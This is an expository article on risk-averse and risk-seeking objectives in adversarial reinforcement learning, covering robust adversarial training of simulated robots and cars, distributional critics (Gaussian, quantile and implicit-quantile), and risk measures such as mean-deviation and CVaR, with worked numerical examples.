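# Risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives in adversarial reinforcement learning

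## Training against an adversary, and what risk-averse and risk-seeking mean

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Adversarial reinforcement learning adds a second learner, the adversary, which earns more when the first learner, the protagonist, earns less. The adversary is there to make training harder, and only the protagonist is used afterwards. In the standard version, both learners optimise their average reward, so the protagonist can still do very badly in occasional episodes. Since 2019, some researchers have therefore given the protagonist a risk-averse objective, which puts extra weight on its own bad outcomes, and the adversary a risk-seeking one, which puts extra weight on its own good outcomes.

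### Policies that fail outside their simulator

Robots and driving systems mostly learn in simulation, because falling over or crashing in the real world is expensive. They can then fail when the real world differs from the simulator. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg, whose simulated training had covered added loads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2. The real robot failed all five trials with 15 kg mounted on its torso and all five trials on a plastic sheet coated with oil.

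An obvious remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings at random during training. It seems to help with modest changes. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a robot trained on a single friction value fell in three of ten forward walks across a slippery floor, while one trained on a range of values fell in none of ten. With only ten walks each, the difference could be partly luck. Wider randomisation can also produce the wrong behaviour. When Dai and colleagues widened the ranges to loads of 20 kg and friction as low as 0.05, which covered both of their hard conditions, the simulated robot sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees. This kept it stable, but the task was upright walking, so they counted it as a failure every time.

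For a self-driving car, other drivers are the part of the world most likely to differ from training. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) tested 14 driving planners after replacing the simulator's rule-following traffic, which reacts only to the vehicle ahead, with a traffic model learned from recorded human driving. Nearly all the scores fell. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning among the rule-following cars, lost only 3 points out of 100 on the standard test, but its score on lane changes in dense traffic fell from 66 to 29. The dense-traffic test had only ten scenarios, some of them close to impossible. More realistic traffic doesn't always lower scores, either. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) used a different learned traffic model and found that some learned planners did better in it, while rule-based planners did worse. It seems safe to conclude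 only that a planner's score among one population of drivers is a poor guide to its score among another.

### The game

In reinforcement learning, a *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. An *action* is what the learner does next, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from states, possibly with some randomness. Each step yields a *reward*. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because of chance, the same policy gives different returns in different episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

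Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extended this picture to two learners with opposite goals. In a *two-player zero-sum Markov game* both players observe the current state s. The protagonist picks an action a using its policy μ, the adversary picks an action b using its policy ν, and the next state depends, perhaps with some chance, on s, a and b alone. A single reward function r(s, a, b) serves both players, because one tries to raise it and the other to lower it. The protagonist's problem is then

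max_μ min_ν J(μ, ν), where J(μ, ν) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ].

For each protagonist policy μ, the inner minimum is its expected return against the adversary that lowers that return the most. The outer maximum selects the μ for which this minimum is highest. In Littman's words, each policy is judged by "the opponent that makes it look the worst".

With finitely many states and actions, it does not matter whether the agent or the adversary commits to a policy first, even if the other player knows that policy when replying. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that max-min and min-max are then equal. The game has a *saddle point*, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. These policies may have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where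 any fixed choice loses to an opponent who has noticed it. Training may not reach the saddle point, and with neural networks it often does not, because the joint optimisation is hard.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) turned the game into a practical method for training simulated robots. Wu and colleagues still describe the method, known as RARL, as a dominant paradigm. It starts from the idea in control theory that an error in the simulator affects the robot like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles a push at the foot against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands every push an opponent can deliver should therefore also withstand wrong friction and mass, without anyone having to list the simulator's possible errors. Pinto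 and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and it can hold only to the extent that pushes at the chosen points can imitate the effects of those errors.

The protagonist controls the robot's motors. The adversary applies forces at points the designers chose: both feet of a two-legged walker, the single foot of a hopper, the torso and feet of a running "half-cheetah", and the centre of a pendulum balanced on a cart. At each step the protagonist receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r. Much the same setup is still used today. *UACER* (2025), for example, leaves the protagonist its normal actions in its experiments and gives the adversary a disturbance force with a fixed maximum.

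Training alternates between the players:

1. Both policies start as networks with random parameters.
2. With the adversary's policy frozen, the pair play a batch of episodes and an optimiser updates the protagonist to raise its return. This step repeats a set number of times.
3. With the protagonist's policy frozen, the pair play fresh episodes and the optimiser updates the adversary to lower that return, again a set number of times.
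4. The cycle starts again from step 2, in most of the 2017 tasks for 500 rounds.

The adversary has to keep learning, because the protagonist could overfit to a fixed adversary's behavior. If the adversary is allowed no force, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is allowed too much, the protagonist can never succeed and learns nothing. Even with a reasonable limit on force, the adversary may learn faster than the protagonist and make training unstable, a problem that *Taming the Adversary* (2026) traces through several later studies.

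Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts and compared them with policies trained by the same optimiser without an adversary. On the four locomotion tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average return, even when nothing disturbed the robot at test time. Results for the single best policies were more mixed. RARL's best policy scored higher on the walker (5,854 against 5,418) and the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093), slightly lower on the hopper and the swimmer, and the same on the pendulum. When they changed the robots' mass and the floor's friction after training, the RARL policies generally kept more of their return. This is evidence that pushes during training can stand in for modelling errors, at least in these simulations.

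### What an expected return can hide

The quantity J is still an average over episodes, so it counts disasters only in proportion to their probability, and a small steady gain can outweigh them. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A learner repeatedly chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky action with reward +1. Each risky action has a 1% chance of moving it to a state where it receives −10 per step for ever. With γ = 0.9 the bad state is worth −100, so the value V of always taking the risk satisfies V = 1 + 0.9(0.99V − 0.01 × 100), which gives V ≈ 0.917. Always playing safe is worth 0. The policy with the best expected return therefore takes the risk every time, although after 69 steps it is more likely than not to have ended in the bad state.

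Pinto and colleagues called the expected return over all possible simulator settings a risk-neutral goal. They said they wanted high returns in the worst fraction α of settings instead, using the adversary's strength in place of α. But they judged each setting by its *expected* return, so a crash that happens once in a thousand episodes within a setting is averaged out before the settings are ranked.

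Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) raise a related problem with the adversary in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of one car suddenly hitting another. They argue that an adversary that only lowers total reward may do so through steady, minor disruption, and that a protagonist that never experiences a collision in training will not learn to guard against one. This seems right when the adversary's attempts to cause a collision succeed only occasionally. If it can cause a crash every time, lowering the average reward will lead it to do so anyway. Pan and colleagues' method and Minimax DSAC (2020) respond to this problem by adding risk terms to both players' objectives.

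### Three attitudes to risk, and whose return is whose

Suppose the protagonist can choose between two options. Option A gives it a return of 8 for certain. Option B gives it 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so the mean return is also 8. A *risk-neutral* protagonist is indifferent because it considers only the mean. A *risk-averse* one gives extra weight to its own bad outcomes, here the −10, and chooses A. A *risk-seeking* one gives extra weight to its own good outcomes, here the 10, and chooses B.

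Now let the adversary do the choosing. Its return is the negative of the protagonist's, so every number changes sign:

| | Option A, certain | Option B, nine times in ten | Option B, once in ten | Mean of either option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's return | 8 | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Adversary's return | −8 | −10 | 10 | −8 |

The adversary's best possible outcome is the 10 in option B, which it gets when the protagonist gets −10. A risk-seeking adversary puts extra weight on this outcome and so chooses B, even though B fails to hurt the protagonist nine times in ten. A risk-averse adversary would choose A, because A rules out its worst outcome, in which the protagonist gets 10.

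The labels "averse" and "seeking" always refer to a player's own return, even in formulas that mention only the protagonist's. For example, an adversary that minimises the mean of the protagonist's worst tenth of returns is risk-seeking, because the protagonist's worst tenth is the adversary's best tenth. This is easy to miss because the formula looks like a risk-averse objective with "min" in place of "max". A risk-averse protagonist tries to raise the same end of the distribution that a risk-seeking adversary tries to lower.

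Outside toy gambles, the options rarely have equal means, and when the means differ, both risk aversion and risk seeking lower the average return. In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a risk-neutral policy for a simulated spacecraft ended in a net loss on 12.9% of missions. A risk-averse policy cut that to 7.5% and improved the worst result in 12,000 evaluations from −22.6 to −14.8, but lowered the expected value by about a quarter. In a grid-world experiment from *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), where pursuing the best case lowers the mean, a strongly risk-seeking agent reached the highest possible return, about 4.5, roughly one time in eight.

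### Randomness and ignorance

The one-in-ten chance in option B is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcomes themselves that would remain however long the learner practised. If the learner did not know whether the chance was one in ten or one in three, that would be *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would remove. In reinforcement learning, aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in rewards, state transitions and policies (*Stochastic Actor-Critic*, 2026).

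Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty need different measurements. A common approach is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn from different samples of the data, and have each predict a whole distribution of returns. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), disagreement between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of their averaged prediction measures aleatoric uncertainty. If every network has learned that option B fails one time in ten, the networks agree but B is still just as risky, so a penalty on disagreement alone would not discourage the agent from choosing it.

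Uncertainty about an unfamiliar floor is mainly epistemic. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) treats changed friction in a deterministic simulator this way because a model trained on varying friction could learn to identify it. Uncertainty about a gust of wind that no sensor could foresee would be aleatoric. A protagonist trained on thousands of gusts can therefore be very cautious about them without having learned how to act on ice.

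### Worst case and average under varied conditions

*Worst-case generalisation* means performance under the least favourable condition in a stated set E of conditions not used in training. If J(μ; e) is the expected return of policy μ under condition e, the worst case is the minimum of J(μ; e) over E. Average performance is the mean over E, and a policy can have a high mean while failing completely under some condition in E.

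Littman compared two policies in a simple grid version of soccer. The first was trained with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without accounting for an opponent's best reply. It won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy never scored against the challenger. The second policy, trained on the max-min objective, won only 53.7% of its games against the hand-written player, but it won 37.5% against a challenger trained to beat it. Anyone who tested only against the random and hand-written players would have chosen the Q-learning policy, which did worse against a trained adversary.

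Random disturbance is a weak substitute for a trained adversary in robotics as well. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tests policies under no disturbance, under random noise on the actions, and against the worst of several adversaries trained against the finished policy. RARL policies coped relatively well with the noise, and the advantage of the paper's own method, which trains against a group of adversaries, appeared in the tests against trained adversaries. Even these tests can miss weaknesses, because an adversary that finds none may just have learned badly.

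Risk aversion is therefore a separate property from worst-case generalisation, because it concerns bad episodes under given conditions rather than bad conditions. For example, a walking policy might never fall at a friction coefficient of 1.0 but fall every time at 0.3. Giving more weight to bad episodes at 1.0 would not reveal this failure, because the policy has no bad episodes there. Risk-sensitive training might still help at 0.3, but that claim needs both an argument and measurements on a set of conditions fixed in advance.

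## Learning the distribution of returns when two players act

A learner that weighs bad outcomes more heavily than good ones, or the reverse, needs to estimate how probable each outcome is. Standard actor-critic methods train an *actor* network, which is the policy, and a *critic* network, which estimates only the expected return of an action so that the actor can shift towards better ones. A *distributional critic* estimates the whole return distribution. In a zero-sum game, both players can use the same distributional critic, because negating every return in the protagonist's distribution gives the adversary's.

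### The Bellman equation for two players

Critics learn from single steps, without waiting for an episode to end, by using the *Bellman equation*: the expected return of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from whatever comes next. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the expectations and applied the same rule to the random return itself. Ren, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Minimax Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, added the adversary. Leaving aside an entropy bonus, which comes in further below, their version amounts to

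Z(s, a, b) =ᴰ r(s, a, b) + γ Z(S′, A′, B′).

Z(s, a, b) is the protagonist's return when the protagonist plays a and the adversary plays b in state s, and they then follow their policies μ and ν. S′ is the next state, and A′ and B′ are the next actions, drawn from μ and ν at S′. The sign =ᴰ means the two sides have the same probability distribution, though they may differ in any particular episode. The mean of Z(s, a, b) is the ordinary action value Q(s, a, b).

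The equation takes the return distribution at each possible next state and pair of next actions, shrinks it towards zero by the factor γ, shifts it by the reward, and mixes the results in proportion to their probabilities. The adversary's current action b is a fixed input, but its next action B′ is random if its policy is random, and this randomness widens the distribution that the protagonist faces.

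The rest of this section uses Ren and colleagues' driving task as an example. A car receives +110 for getting through a crossing and −110 for a collision. If the chance of a collision is 10%, and we ignore discounting and the task's small time penalty, the return has a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of 66, although no episode has a return near 88.

### A Gaussian critic

The simplest distributional critic has two outputs, a mean Q and a standard deviation σ, and treats the return as a bell curve. Minimax DSAC takes this critic from a single-agent method, DSAC (distributional soft actor-critic), which Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements*, describe in full and improve. With two players, one update goes as follows:

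1. Draw a stored step (s, a, b, r, s′) from memory.
2. Sample next actions a′ and b′ from slowly updated copies of the two policies, and a return z from a slowly updated copy of the critic at (s′, a′, b′). These copies, called target networks, keep the target from jumping about.
3. Form the target y = r + γz.
4. Change Q and σ so as to make y more probable, which means lowering the loss (y − Q)²/(2σ²) + log σ.

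Gradient descent on this loss changes Q by (y − Q)/σ² and σ by ((y − Q)² − σ²)/σ³, each scaled by the learning rate, so σ grows when the size of the error is larger than σ and shrinks when it is smaller. Because the error is squared, rare disasters dominate the updates to σ. At the crossing, with Q = 88 and σ = 20, a pass raises σ by about 0.01 and a crash raises it by about 4.9, before this scaling.

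Such jolts can wreck training, so DSAC clips the target when it updates σ, keeping y within a bound c of Q. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, the original DSAC used c = 20. Clipping keeps training stable, but σ can then never settle above 20, because its update never uses an error larger than 20. In the example, the pass and the crash both count as errors of 20, so the update to σ is zero and σ cannot reach its true value of 66. Ren and colleagues write the clip around the whole target, which would also limit updates to the mean.

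Duan and colleagues' improved version, DSAC-T, sets c to three times the average σ in the current batch of data. It also updates Q towards the expected target instead of a random draw, and trains two critics and uses the one with the lower mean. On a simulated humanoid, the average final return rose from 9,074 to 10,829, and on the hopper, an average overestimate of 2,172 became an underestimate of 7. These changes improve the estimate of the mean and raise the mean itself, but clipping can still hide a rare crash. At a 10% crash rate, the crash lies exactly three standard deviations below the mean, so the clip doesn't change it. At 5%, the true standard deviation is 48, but if the rest of the batch looks similar, the estimate would shrink to about 14. This underestimate hardly matters for a risk-neutral agent, but it matters a lot for players whose objectives contain σ.

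Even a perfectly fitted Gaussian has the wrong shape here. It has a single peak at 88, puts 37% of the probability above 110, where no return can fall, and gives a return of −110 or worse a probability of about 0.1% instead of 10%. The mean of its worst tenth is −28 instead of −110, so a score computed from the worst returns would badly understate the danger. A mean-deviation score would be unaffected, because the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation are both correct.

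### A fixed set of quantiles

The quantile at level τ is the return below which a fraction τ of returns fall. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) trained a critic with N outputs, θ₁ to θ_N, to estimate the quantiles at the evenly spaced levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N). Each output is a learned return with a fixed probability of 1/N. An earlier method by Bellemare and colleagues, C51, instead fixes 51 possible returns and learns their probabilities. Unlike C51, the quantile method can be used without knowing the range of returns in advance.

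The training loss is lopsided. If a target lies above an estimate, the error counts with weight τ, and if it lies below, with weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.1 the two sides balance when nine times as many targets lie above the estimate as below it, which is what makes it the 0.1-quantile. For a critic stored as a table, Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, write the resulting update as

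θᵢ ← θᵢ + step size × (τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ).

Take N = 4, a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9. The current estimates for (s, a, b) are −40, 60, 90 and 100. After the step, the critic looks up the next state with freshly sampled actions for both players and finds −110, 80, 100 and 110. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 1 gives four targets: −100, 71, 89 and 98. With a step size of 8, the update is:

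| Level τᵢ | Current estimate | Share of targets below it | τᵢ minus share | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −40 | 1/4 | −0.125 | −41 |
| 0.375 | 60 | 1/4 | +0.125 | 61 |
| 0.625 | 90 | 3/4 | −0.125 | 89 |
| 0.875 | 100 | 4/4 | −0.125 | 99 |

The lowest estimate is 60 points above the nearest target below it and the highest is 2 points above its nearest target, but both move by 1. The update depends only on the order of the estimates and targets, not on the distances between them, so a crash cannot make the update extremely large as it can with a Gaussian critic, and the targets don't need clipping. The drawback is that a badly wrong estimate takes many steps to correct.

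With neural networks, Dabney and colleagues suspected that the abrupt change of slope at zero error would hurt, so they rounded it off. Their *quantile Huber loss* treats errors smaller than a threshold κ as squared errors and larger ones as before:

ρ(u) = |τ − 1{u < 0}| × L(u), where L(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − κ/2) otherwise.

u is the target minus the estimate, and 1{u < 0} is 1 when the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. With κ = 1, the pushes in the table stay the same because every target there is at least 1 away from every estimate. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) still trains its critic with this loss and fixed levels.

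Quantile estimates can show two peaks, with one cluster near −110 and another near +110, but only if there are enough quantiles. With four quantiles, the lowest level is 0.125. If a crash has a 10% chance, the true 0.125-quantile is +110, so even a perfectly trained critic would not show the crash. A crash of probability p is reliably visible only with more than 1/(2p) quantiles, which means more than 50 for a crash that happens once in a hundred crossings.

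Estimating more quantiles takes more data, though. The estimate at level 0.01 depends on events that occur about once in a hundred visits. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that, when the estimates are stored in a table and the policy is fixed, the largest error over m quantiles after T updates shrinks like √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of quantiles therefore takes about twice as many updates for the same accuracy. Updates pull extreme quantiles only weakly towards their correct values, but they also fluctuate less, which partly compensates. The proof assumes that rewards have a smooth probability density, which is not the case when crashing incurs a lump-sum penalty.

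### The quantile level as an input

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed levels. Their network, IQN, takes the level τ as an additional input and outputs the return at that level, so the same network can answer for τ = 0.01 or τ = 0.5. In the two-player case, one update draws several levels τᵢ at random between 0 and 1 for the current step and a separate set τ′ⱼ for the next. It computes every pairwise error

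δᵢⱼ = r + γ Z(s′, a′, b′; τ′ⱼ) − Z(s, a, b; τᵢ),

and lowers the average quantile Huber loss of these errors (scaled by 1/κ), using τᵢ as the level.

With IQN, the size of the network and the amount of training limit the detail of the learned distribution, rather than the number of outputs. The rare end of the distribution still gets little training. If each update draws 32 quantile levels, only about one update in four includes a level below 0.01. Scarce data also remains a problem, since a network trained on three crashes can only interpolate between them. IQN is useful for risk-sensitive work because the actor can sample the bad levels more often than the good ones, or the reverse, which makes the same critic risk-averse or risk-seeking.

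### Which critics researchers use now

No single way of representing the distribution of returns has proved best. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) use quantiles in *DSAC* because, they argue, a Gaussian may miss lopsided distributions and heavy tails. Their critic can use quantile levels that are fixed, random (as in IQN) or learned. Duan and colleagues' method has the same name but uses a Gaussian. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes Ma and Chen's method as the most recent state of the art in distributional actor-critic methods and adopts its architecture. *FastDSAC* (2026), by contrast, pairs a Gaussian critic with fast parallel simulation. It scored higher than a C51 critic on all nine humanoid tasks in the comparison, and about twice as high on one balancing task. C51's weakness was probably its fixed range, since its score on a basketball task depended heavily on which range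 the experimenters chose. The comparison doesn't show how a Gaussian critic would perform against one that uses quantiles.

Newer critics use generative models to represent return distributions with more complicated shapes. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (2026) models the quantile function with a diffusion process, and *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) uses a flow model to capture several peaks and skew. But the flow method's actor maximises the mean of the learned distribution, as do the distributional agents in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

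Learning the distribution evidently helps even when the actor uses only the mean. In *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), replacing the distributional critic with an ordinary one clearly lowered performance on three locomotion tasks. The reasons are still partly conjecture. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that the critic learns more stably when it represents "losing" and "surviving" separately instead of averaging them into a value that never occurs, and their plots from the game *Pong* do show two peaks. But in many other cases their learned distributions looked close to Gaussian. Most of the evidence for distributional critics is of limited use for risk-sensitive training because it consists of high average scores, which an agent can achieve even when its estimate of the lower tail is badly wrong.

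### Disagreement between critics is a different quantity

An ensemble of critics also produces a variance, which is easily confused with the variance of returns. Suppose several critics each estimate the mean return at the crossing from their own n independent attempts. The standard deviation of their estimates will be about 66/√n, which is 6.6 after 100 attempts and 0.66 after 10,000. The standard deviation of the returns, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty, is 66 in both cases.

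Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, measure both uncertainty from limited data and randomness in the returns by training several quantile critics from different random starting points. All the critics learn from the same target, so their predictions converge where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. The spread of each critic's own quantiles measures the randomness in the returns, but early in training, before the quantiles have settled, it also reflects uncertainty from limited training.

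The protagonist should avoid a wide spread of returns, or at least a long lower tail, both during training and afterwards, but how it should treat disagreement depends on the stage. Kanazawa and colleagues' agent seeks out disagreement during training, because that is where it has most to learn, and they propose treating disagreement as a warning sign once the agent is in use. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) controls a power network with several IQN critics and uses their epistemic uncertainty as such a warning, to decide when to switch to a fallback action.

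A risk-seeking adversary should seek a wide spread of protagonist returns, because rare crashes occur where returns vary widely. Disagreement among return estimates can direct it towards disturbances it has not yet tried, but is a poor permanent objective. An unfamiliar disturbance may be harmless, and the disagreement shrinks with more data whether or not the disturbance is dangerous.

This affects how to interpret the method of Pan and colleagues, which, according to Ren and colleagues, measures risk by the variance across an ensemble of value networks. A protagonist penalised for this variance during training will tend to avoid what it most needs to practise, and the penalty will shrink as data accumulates, even where crashes remain just as likely. With equal amounts of data, disagreement between the networks would still rank a riskier action above a safer one, because 66/√n is proportional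 to the spread of returns. The ranking breaks down when some actions have much more data than others, as they usually do once a policy has begun to favour them.

### What an adversary adds to the difficulty

**Replay data from earlier adversaries.** The critic learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps, many of which the protagonist played against earlier versions of the adversary. These old steps still give valid targets for the current pair of players. Once s, a and b are fixed, the reward and the next state do not depend on which version of the adversary chose b, and the update samples b′ afresh from a recent policy. This works only if the buffer records the adversary's action, as Ren and colleagues' does, and the target uses the reward from only one stored step. A target that summed the rewards of five stored steps would include four later moves by an earlier adversary. The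 remaining problem is that a new adversary may steer the game into states for which the buffer holds almost no data.

When the adversary's policy changes, the correct return distribution can change too, even if the protagonist's policy stays fixed. Suppose the protagonist's return is certain to be 50 against an earlier adversary and certain to be −50 against the current one. A critic trained on equal numbers of targets from both periods will estimate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50, although the return is certain against either adversary. Risk terms in the objective would then respond to changes in the adversary during training as if they were risk in the environment. Bellemare and colleagues noted a similar effect with a single agent, where learning from a changing policy is one reason a deterministic Atari game can appear random to the critic.

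The slowly updated target networks smooth out the changes but lag behind the current networks. In Duan and colleagues' settings, each target network moves 0.5% of the way towards its current network per update, so it takes about 140 updates to cover half the distance. Freezing one player while the other learns, as Pinto and colleagues did, removes part of the problem.

**A bonus inside the return.** Soft actor-critic methods reward the protagonist for acting unpredictably, which keeps it exploring. The bonus for an action a′ is −η log μ(a′|s′), where η sets its size, and it is larger for less likely actions. With this bonus, the target in the Gaussian update becomes

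y = r + γ(z − η log μ(a′|s′)).

The learned distribution then includes the bonus as well as the rewards. For a Gaussian policy with d action dimensions, before any limits on the actions, the bonus has a standard deviation of η√(d/2) at every step. This is 2.9η for the simulated humanoid, which has 17 action dimensions. A penalty on the critic's spread would count this variation as risk.

In Ren and colleagues' version, the return includes the protagonist's bonus but none for the adversary, so the adversary can lower its objective by driving the protagonist into states where it acts more predictably, even if the protagonist loses no reward. They also adjust η automatically to hold the policy's randomness near a chosen level, so the bonus need not vanish during training. Training a separate critic on rewards alone would stop the adversary from exploiting the bonus, but would require another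 network.

### What is proved, and for which case

When both policies stay fixed, repeating the distributional Bellman update leads to the true return distributions from any starting point. Bellemare and colleagues proved this for one agent by showing that the update is a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two estimates of the return distributions by at most γ. They used the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. The result also holds for two agents, because two fixed policies that pick a and b amount to one fixed policy that picks the pair (a, b).

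Dabney and colleagues showed in 2017 that the update remains a contraction after rounding to N quantiles, if distance is measured as the largest gap between matching quantiles. Rowland and colleagues then proved, for critics stored as tables, that learning from sampled steps converges with probability 1. It may converge to a set of answers instead of a single one, as *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) also explains. In the crossing example, the lowest of five quantile levels is 0.1, so if the crash rate is exactly 10%, any number between −110 and 110 is a valid 0.1-quantile.

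The guarantee for Gaussian critics is weaker. Fitting by likelihood minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, under which the Bellman update is not a contraction. But the target's mean and variance depend only on the means and variances one step later, and Bellemare and colleagues show that these converge. An unclipped Gaussian critic should therefore, in principle, learn the right mean and spread, though not necessarily the right shape. None of these results covers neural networks.

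In the single-agent case, the expected return still converges when the policy improves during learning, but the distribution of returns may not. Bellemare and colleagues give a small example. An agent moves from a first state to a second, where it can take a certain 0 or gamble on +1.01 or −0.99 with equal chances. The gamble is better by 0.01 on average. Suppose the critic's predictions for both outcomes of the gamble are 0.02 too low. The certain 0 then has the higher predicted mean, so the next update sets the prediction for the first state to a certain 0, when the true return is close to +1 or −1. The error in the predicted outcomes has grown from 0.02 to about 1, while the predicted mean is off by only 0.01. If the two options have exactly equal means, some tie-breaking rules can make the predicted distribution alternate forever.

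Near-ties in expected return are normal in games. At a saddle point where a player has to randomise, every action it uses must have the same expected return against the opponent's policy, or it would drop the worse ones. The returns of those actions can still have very different spreads. The learned distribution is therefore least stable where the risk terms most affect which action is chosen.

For a single agent, Ma and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus singles out one optimal policy, so the return distributions converge to a single distribution even though the update is still not a contraction. Their proof assumes that the policy depends on the mean of Z, with no risk term. For expected returns, the two-player game has its own Bellman equation, and *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) notes that solving it is sufficient for optimal play. These proofs don't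 establish whether the return distribution converges when both players improve at once using risk-adjusted scores. That question applies to Minimax DSAC, which updates the critic and both policies in every round. The results for fixed policies apply to it only approximately, and only while the two policies change slowly enough for the critic to keep up.

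## Computing a risk-averse or risk-seeking score from the distribution

To choose between actions, a player needs one number for each, which a risk measure computes from the learned return distribution. Suppose that, in some state and with the adversary's action held fixed, the critic has learned five equally likely returns for each of two protagonist actions:

- Action A: −10, 4, 6, 8, 12
- Action B: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

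The means are 4 and 3, so a risk-neutral protagonist chooses A. A risk-averse protagonist's choice depends on the risk measure and its settings. The adversary can apply the same formulas to its own returns.

### Mean minus a penalty for spread

The simplest measures are the two mean-deviation scores,

mean − λ × standard deviation, and mean − λ × variance.

A positive λ makes the player risk-averse and a negative λ makes it risk-seeking. A Gaussian critic outputs the mean and standard deviation directly. With N quantile outputs θ₁ to θ_N, the mean m is their average, the variance is the average of (θᵢ − m)², and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

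A's returns have a variance of 56 and a standard deviation of 7.48, while B's have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. With λ = 0.1, the standard-deviation score is 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 for A and 3 − 0.14 = 2.86 for B, so the protagonist takes A. The variance score is 4 − 5.6 = −1.6 for A and 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 for B, so the protagonist takes B. The same λ gives opposite choices because variance is measured in squared units of reward. The two actions tie at λ = 0.165 with the standard deviation and at λ = 0.0185 with the variance, so it helps to check which score a paper uses before copying its λ.

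The variance score also depends on the scale of the rewards. If we divide every reward by 10, the standard-deviation scores shrink by the same factor and A still scores higher. The variances shrink by a factor of 100, so the variance scores become 0.344 for A and 0.298 for B, and A now scores higher on this measure too. In *An Alternative to Variance*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) list this sensitivity among the reasons variance penalties can stop a policy from learning. They replace the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent returns and scales in proportion to the rewards.

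*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps variance as the penalty because it has a single parameter and matches what engineers mean by process variability. An ordinary critic doesn't estimate variance, so earlier methods trained a second critic to do it. Panda and colleagues instead use the spread of the value estimates. In one version, the penalty is the variance across an ensemble of value tables, so it measures disagreement among the tables, not the variance of returns. Their convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, so it doesn't show that the agent ends up maximising mean minus variance. The penalty still seems to have been useful, since another version cut the standard deviation of episode returns by 63% in a case study on superconductor manufacturing. With a distributional critic, the variance of returns can be computed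 from the estimated distribution, so no substitute is needed.

### Averaging the worst or the best returns

CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. With evenly spaced quantiles, it is the average of the lowest αN outputs. At α = 0.4, CVaR is (−10 + 4)/2 = −3 for A and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for B, so the protagonist takes B. Upper-tail CVaR, the mean of the best fraction α, is 10 for A and 4.5 for B, so a risk-seeking protagonist takes A.

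When α cuts through the middle of an outcome, the safe definition is

CVaR_α(Z) = max_q { q − E[max(q − Z, 0)] / α },

where the best threshold q is the α-quantile. At α = 0.3, A's worst 30% contains all of the −10 and half of the 4, so CVaR is (0.2 × −10 + 0.1 × 4)/0.3 = −5.33. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, warns against the common shortcut of averaging every return at or below the quantile, which here would give −3. The warning applies to driving tasks, where a lump-sum crash penalty puts many episodes at nearly the same return.

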